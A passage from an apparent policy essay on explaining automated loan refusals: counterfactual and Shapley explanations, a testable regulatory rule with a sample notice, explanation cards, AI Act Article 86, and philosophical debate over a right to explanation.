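| Contest the decision | May leave out the main reason | Useful if the lender names the reference group | Little use | Best, if the lender also justifies the rule |
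| Change the result | Gives figures that would have been enough | Rarely shows what would be enough | Best in theory, but seldom reliable | Good, if the applicant can judge side effects |
| Expose discrimination | Only if the search may change age, sex or race | Depends on the reference group | Can show how one characteristic stands in for another | Shows direct use of a characteristic, but proxies require data on groups |
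| Audit the lender | Easy to confirm, hard to show that nothing better existed | Easy to recompute once the settings are fixed | Requires following people for years | Easy for a printed rule, hard for a neural network |

To correct an error, the applicant also needs the recorded data, which none of these explanations necessarily includes.

Explanations written for different readers may contradict each other. A lender could tell an applicant that a decision was based on savings and tell an authority that it was based on age. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the lender to produce every version from the same stored record, and by comparing the versions itself.

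### A rule that an authority can test

A regulator could put most of this into five requirements:

1. The notice lists the main inputs as the lender recorded them and says where each came from.
2. For each main factor, it states a change that would have led to approval, or says that no change to that factor alone would have been enough.
3. It gives the range of figures within which each stated change would still have worked.
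4. It ranks the main factors by comparing the applicant with a reference group that the regulator has chosen and the notice names.
5. The lender keeps the inputs, the model version, the cut-off, the reference averages and any random seeds for as long as the applicant can complain or sue.

To test a stated change, the authority takes the stored application, alters only the figures in question and runs it through the whole decision procedure. The outcome must switch to approval. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because an applicant might reach the cut-off and still fail a separate rule, such as an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy.

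Stored records matter because the lender may have replaced its model by the time anyone complains. In a 2025 speech, *AI and Central Banking*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave his personal view that financial decisions based on generative AI must be explainable, replicable, and numerically and legally precise.

For a complex model, the authority can test a range by trying random combinations of figures inside it. If 1 percent of the combinations led to refusal, the chance that 299 random tests would all miss them is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. The authority should also choose which notices to check. If 2 percent of a lender's notices were false, a random sample of 150 would include at least one false notice about 95 percent of the time.

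Some procedures are harder to rerun. A language model may give different answers to the same application, so the regulator would have to set a pass rate, such as approval in 95 of 100 runs. When a human reviews some applications, the lender can state only what the system would have done, such as approve the application without sending it to review. Reviewers should record their reasons when they decide, since nobody can reconstruct them reliably later.

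These tests can show that a statement is false, but not that the lender chose the fairest of several true ones. Requiring a statement for each main factor limits the lender's choice. The authority would still need to test for discrimination directly.

### The notice for the running example

Suppose the regulator chooses all of the previous year's applicants as the reference group. A lender using Rule A could then write:

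> We refused your loan application on 3 March because it scored 50 points and we approve applications that score at least 60. A computer calculated the score and no member of staff reviewed it. We used a yearly income of €40,000, from your application form, and savings of €5,000, from your bank statement. If either figure is wrong, tell us and we will decide again. You get one point for every €1,000 of income and two points for every €1,000 of savings, so your score was 40 + 10 = 50. We give savings more weight because they have predicted repayment better among our customers. Last year's applicants had an average income of €52,000 and average savings of €9,000. Compared with them, you scored 12 points lower for income and 8 points lower for savings. In March we would have approved your application with savings of at least €10,000 and the same income or more. We would also have approved it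 with an income of at least €50,000 and the same savings or more. Our rules may change, so we cannot promise to approve a later application. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision, ask us what score other figures would have given, or complain to the supervisory authority. We used version 4 of our scoring rule and have kept a record of the decision.

An authority can check nearly every sentence. It can cover both ranges by testing only the two stated minimums, because more income or savings never lowers a Rule A score. It can check the claim about repayment against the lender's records of past loans.

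Under Rule B, the lender would instead state its two minimums and add that meeting only one would not have been enough. The applicant could then tell the two rules apart.

A lender with hundreds of inputs could not print its calculation this way. It might also often have to write that changing any single factor would not have led to approval. With the complex models in FinRegLab's study, even improving four inputs was rarely enough. Many applicants would then learn little from an honest notice about what to do next, which is a good argument for requiring simpler models.

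The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center also offers businesses a model letter for replying to requests under Article 86. It covers the input data, the weighting of criteria, the type of algorithm, the output, any human review, the consequences for the person, and whether the system's influence on the decision was high, medium or low. The letter is more complete than the notice above about responsibility and legal grounds, but it has no place for a cut-off, a reference group or a change that would have led to approval. A lender could fill it in with "high" and "decision trees", which would give an authority little to test.

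### Explanation cards

The ranges in the notice were easy to find because Rule A is simple. Günther and colleagues designed their explanation cards for systems whose behaviour the recipient can't see. Each card combines an ordinary explanation with a statement of what the recipient can and can't conclude from it.

Their loan card explains why a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, which gives amounts in Deutschmarks, refused an applicant without savings. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It says this advice remains valid as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks saved and doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might lead to another refusal. The card says similar applicants younger than 26.5, with no checking account and less than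 100 marks saved, would get the same advice.

The software gets these limits from the decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings exceed a certain amount, so each path to an approval sets a range for every figure it tests. The ranges on the path that approves the counterfactual are the limits within which the advice works. To find who else could use the advice, the software shifts those ranges back by the suggested change and keeps only the combinations of figures that the tree now refuses.

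Rule B is a small tree of this kind. It approves applicants with an income of at least 50 and savings of at least 10. Our applicant needs to raise income by 10 and savings by 5, so we move the approval box back by those amounts, to incomes of at least 40 and savings of at least 5. Anyone in that region whom the lender now refuses would be approved after making the same change.

The loan card also reveals more than a plain counterfactual. Its limit of 26.5 years comes from a question about age, so the reader can see that the tree uses age. On another card, for a tree that predicts incomes, the advice for someone with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. According to the card, this advice holds only if their education doesn't go beyond a master's, a condition few people would guess.

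The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to check a model's prediction of heart disease. It takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient and plots their Shapley values for each feature, such as age. The software then varies each patient's age, keeps everything else fixed and records how the prediction changes. Dotted lines on the plot show the largest and smallest changes. The doctor should read the plot as a rough description of how age affects predictions for these patients only if the lines are close together. In one example, the Shapley values suggested that the predicted risk rose with age, but for the patient in question it fell. This can happen because changing the age can also change the Shapley values of other features.

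Günther and colleagues prove that limits like these make Shapley values informative. Suppose that for everyone in some region around the applicant, the value for each input j stays within ε(j) of the applicant's own. Because the values add up to the difference between the score and a fixed average, no score in the region can differ from the applicant's by more than

ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(d)

If the applicant scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and these tolerances add up to 0.1, everyone in the region scores between 0.7 and 0.9. But the theorem sets a low standard, because it would also count the explanation as informative if the tolerances added up to 0.7 and the scores could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The card is useful only if the region is large and the tolerances are small.

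Another theorem concerns whether the plots reflect the model's behaviour. If each input's own value explains all but ε of the variance in its Shapley value across a region, an additive model can approximate the real one there with a mean squared error of at most d² × ε, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and an ε of 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. With 300 inputs and the same ε, the limit is 9, which is too loose to be useful for scores between 0 and 1. A lender whose model has many inputs would have to measure the error directly.

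Günther and colleagues built their counterfactual cards on single decision trees, where a lender could also print the path that led to the refusal. Finding a reliable range for a large neural network is much harder. They accept that the SHAP card is technical and that some cards will only reveal that an explanation is useless. They have not yet tested with users whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, though participants in VanNostrand and colleagues' study could use ranges well.

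They think cards could help providers of high-risk systems meet Article 13 of the AI Act. A deployer could then use the card as material for its explanation to the person under Article 86. This seems right, but the deployer would have to add the cut-off and what its staff did, because a card about the model doesn't cover them.

The details may end up in technical standards. As Günther and colleagues describe, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing standards for the AI Act. Once the EU publishes references to these standards, authorities will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the requirements they cover. The standards could include a test for stated changes or ranges, but standards for providers would not by themselves bind a lender that uses someone else's system.

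### What consumer groups and supervisors want

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, wants guidelines under which companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give reasons for refusing one within a short, fixed time. If an explanation suggested a breach of the AI Act, the person could take the matter to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the act.

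Explaining decisions automatically would help people who don't know they can ask, and would cost little once a lender has a system for writing notices. BEUC also wants explanations to let people recognise whether a company used biased data, failed to validate its system or lacked proper human oversight. But a single refusal can hardly show this, and a company is unlikely to volunteer it. The stored records in the draft rule would give an authority a better chance of finding out.

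The Austrian manuals are more practical. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center advises companies to answer requests within one month and free of charge, by analogy with the GDPR. For insurance, it suggests comparing fictitious policyholders to show how riskier behaviour raises premiums, which is close to a counterfactual. A separate manual for consumers, also called *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), recommends asking for an explanation under both the GDPR and the AI Act, because the boundary between the two rights is unclear.

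The business manual also identifies a serious weakness in the AI Act. As of February 2025, the Act set no direct penalty for breaching Article 86, and without one a precise test would achieve little. By contrast, a company that fails to tell people it is using a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Financial supervisors have mostly treated explainability as a matter of risk to the bank. Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, made explainability a key point in its December 2024 guidance, according to CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss banking law commentary. In Britain, half the firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite this survey as a sign that such firms may struggle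 to meet existing rules.

The FCA is also taking part in Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) reports. The project is building prototypes of tools for explaining the models banks use. Such tools could give supervisors some of the technical capacity that the tests above require.

### The case against relying on individual explanations

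Some legal scholars doubt that a better notice is worth the effort. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards and Veale feared that the search for a right to explanation in the GDPR would distract people or create a "transparency fallacy". Their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes this fallacy as the illusion of a remedy in place of a real one. They see more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments, certification and the rights to erase data or move it elsewhere.

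According to the summary of a 2019 seminar at the University of Edinburgh, Edwards asked whether transparency can work when notice and choice have failed to protect privacy, and whether remedies for individuals suit harms to groups or to society as a whole. The evidence supports doubt about individual remedies for discrimination, since detecting it usually requires comparing many decisions. But an impact assessment won't reveal that a bank has recorded one applicant's savings wrongly. The applicant is most likely to spot that error, but only if the notice shows the figure.

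Selbst and Barocas (2018) make a different objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. Knowing how a model works doesn't show whether its rules are justified. People usually judge this by intuition, which is unreliable here because machine learning is useful partly for finding patterns that defy intuition. A loan applicant may find it absurd that the age of their car counted against them, even if it predicts repayment well, or may accept a plausible factor that predicts nothing. Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how the developers built the model.

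The draft notice takes a small step in that direction by explaining why savings count for more. An authority can check that reason, but the explanation doesn't show which other rules the lender considered or whether one of them would have been fairer. That information belongs in documents for the authority, because few applicants could judge it from a letter.

In philosophy, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though explanations sometimes serve important purposes. A regulator could accept much of this and still require explanations for a limited set of decisions, such as refusals of credit.

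### The moral case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their behaviour around those rules and challenge mistakes or unfairness. Their interest in self-advocacy is especially strong in institutions that they can't realistically avoid and that give others power over them. The right must also be necessary to protect that interest, and it must impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

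Vredenburgh illustrates why explanations are necessary with the case of Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified and was rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known they had grounds to complain. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why a test or factor was used, as well as that it was used.

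A detailed explanation may be too difficult for most people to use, a simple one may leave out what they need, and tailoring one to each person may be too expensive for the institution. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain their general rules and the reasons for them, and that people should have free access to experts who can help, much as caseworkers help people claim benefits. To help them plan, people should also be told what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan.

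An Australian welfare system shows how useful it can be to know the general rule behind a decision. The government's algorithm estimated people's fortnightly earnings by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

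This example supports printing Rule A much more than sending Shapley values. But Vredenburgh is too optimistic about complex models. The argument that explanations aren't too burdensome to provide relies partly on software that produces a simpler version of a model, and that version can mislead people, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's imitation rules did. Vredenburgh accepts somewhat inaccurate rules in some cases, mainly for decisions that distribute benefits. But where the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right would rule out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to meet their requirements. For those decisions, Vredenburgh's position is close to Rudin's.

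The public may need an explanation too. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. This is a reason for a benefits office to publish the rule itself. Private lenders don't govern in the same sense, though they may come close when most of them use the same score.

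Vredenburgh also warns against expecting too much from explanations. Someone who is refused a benefit can't overturn the decision without an appeals process, however good the explanation is. Sometimes it is better to make each decision matter less. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, for instance, an applicant would depend less on understanding any one of them.
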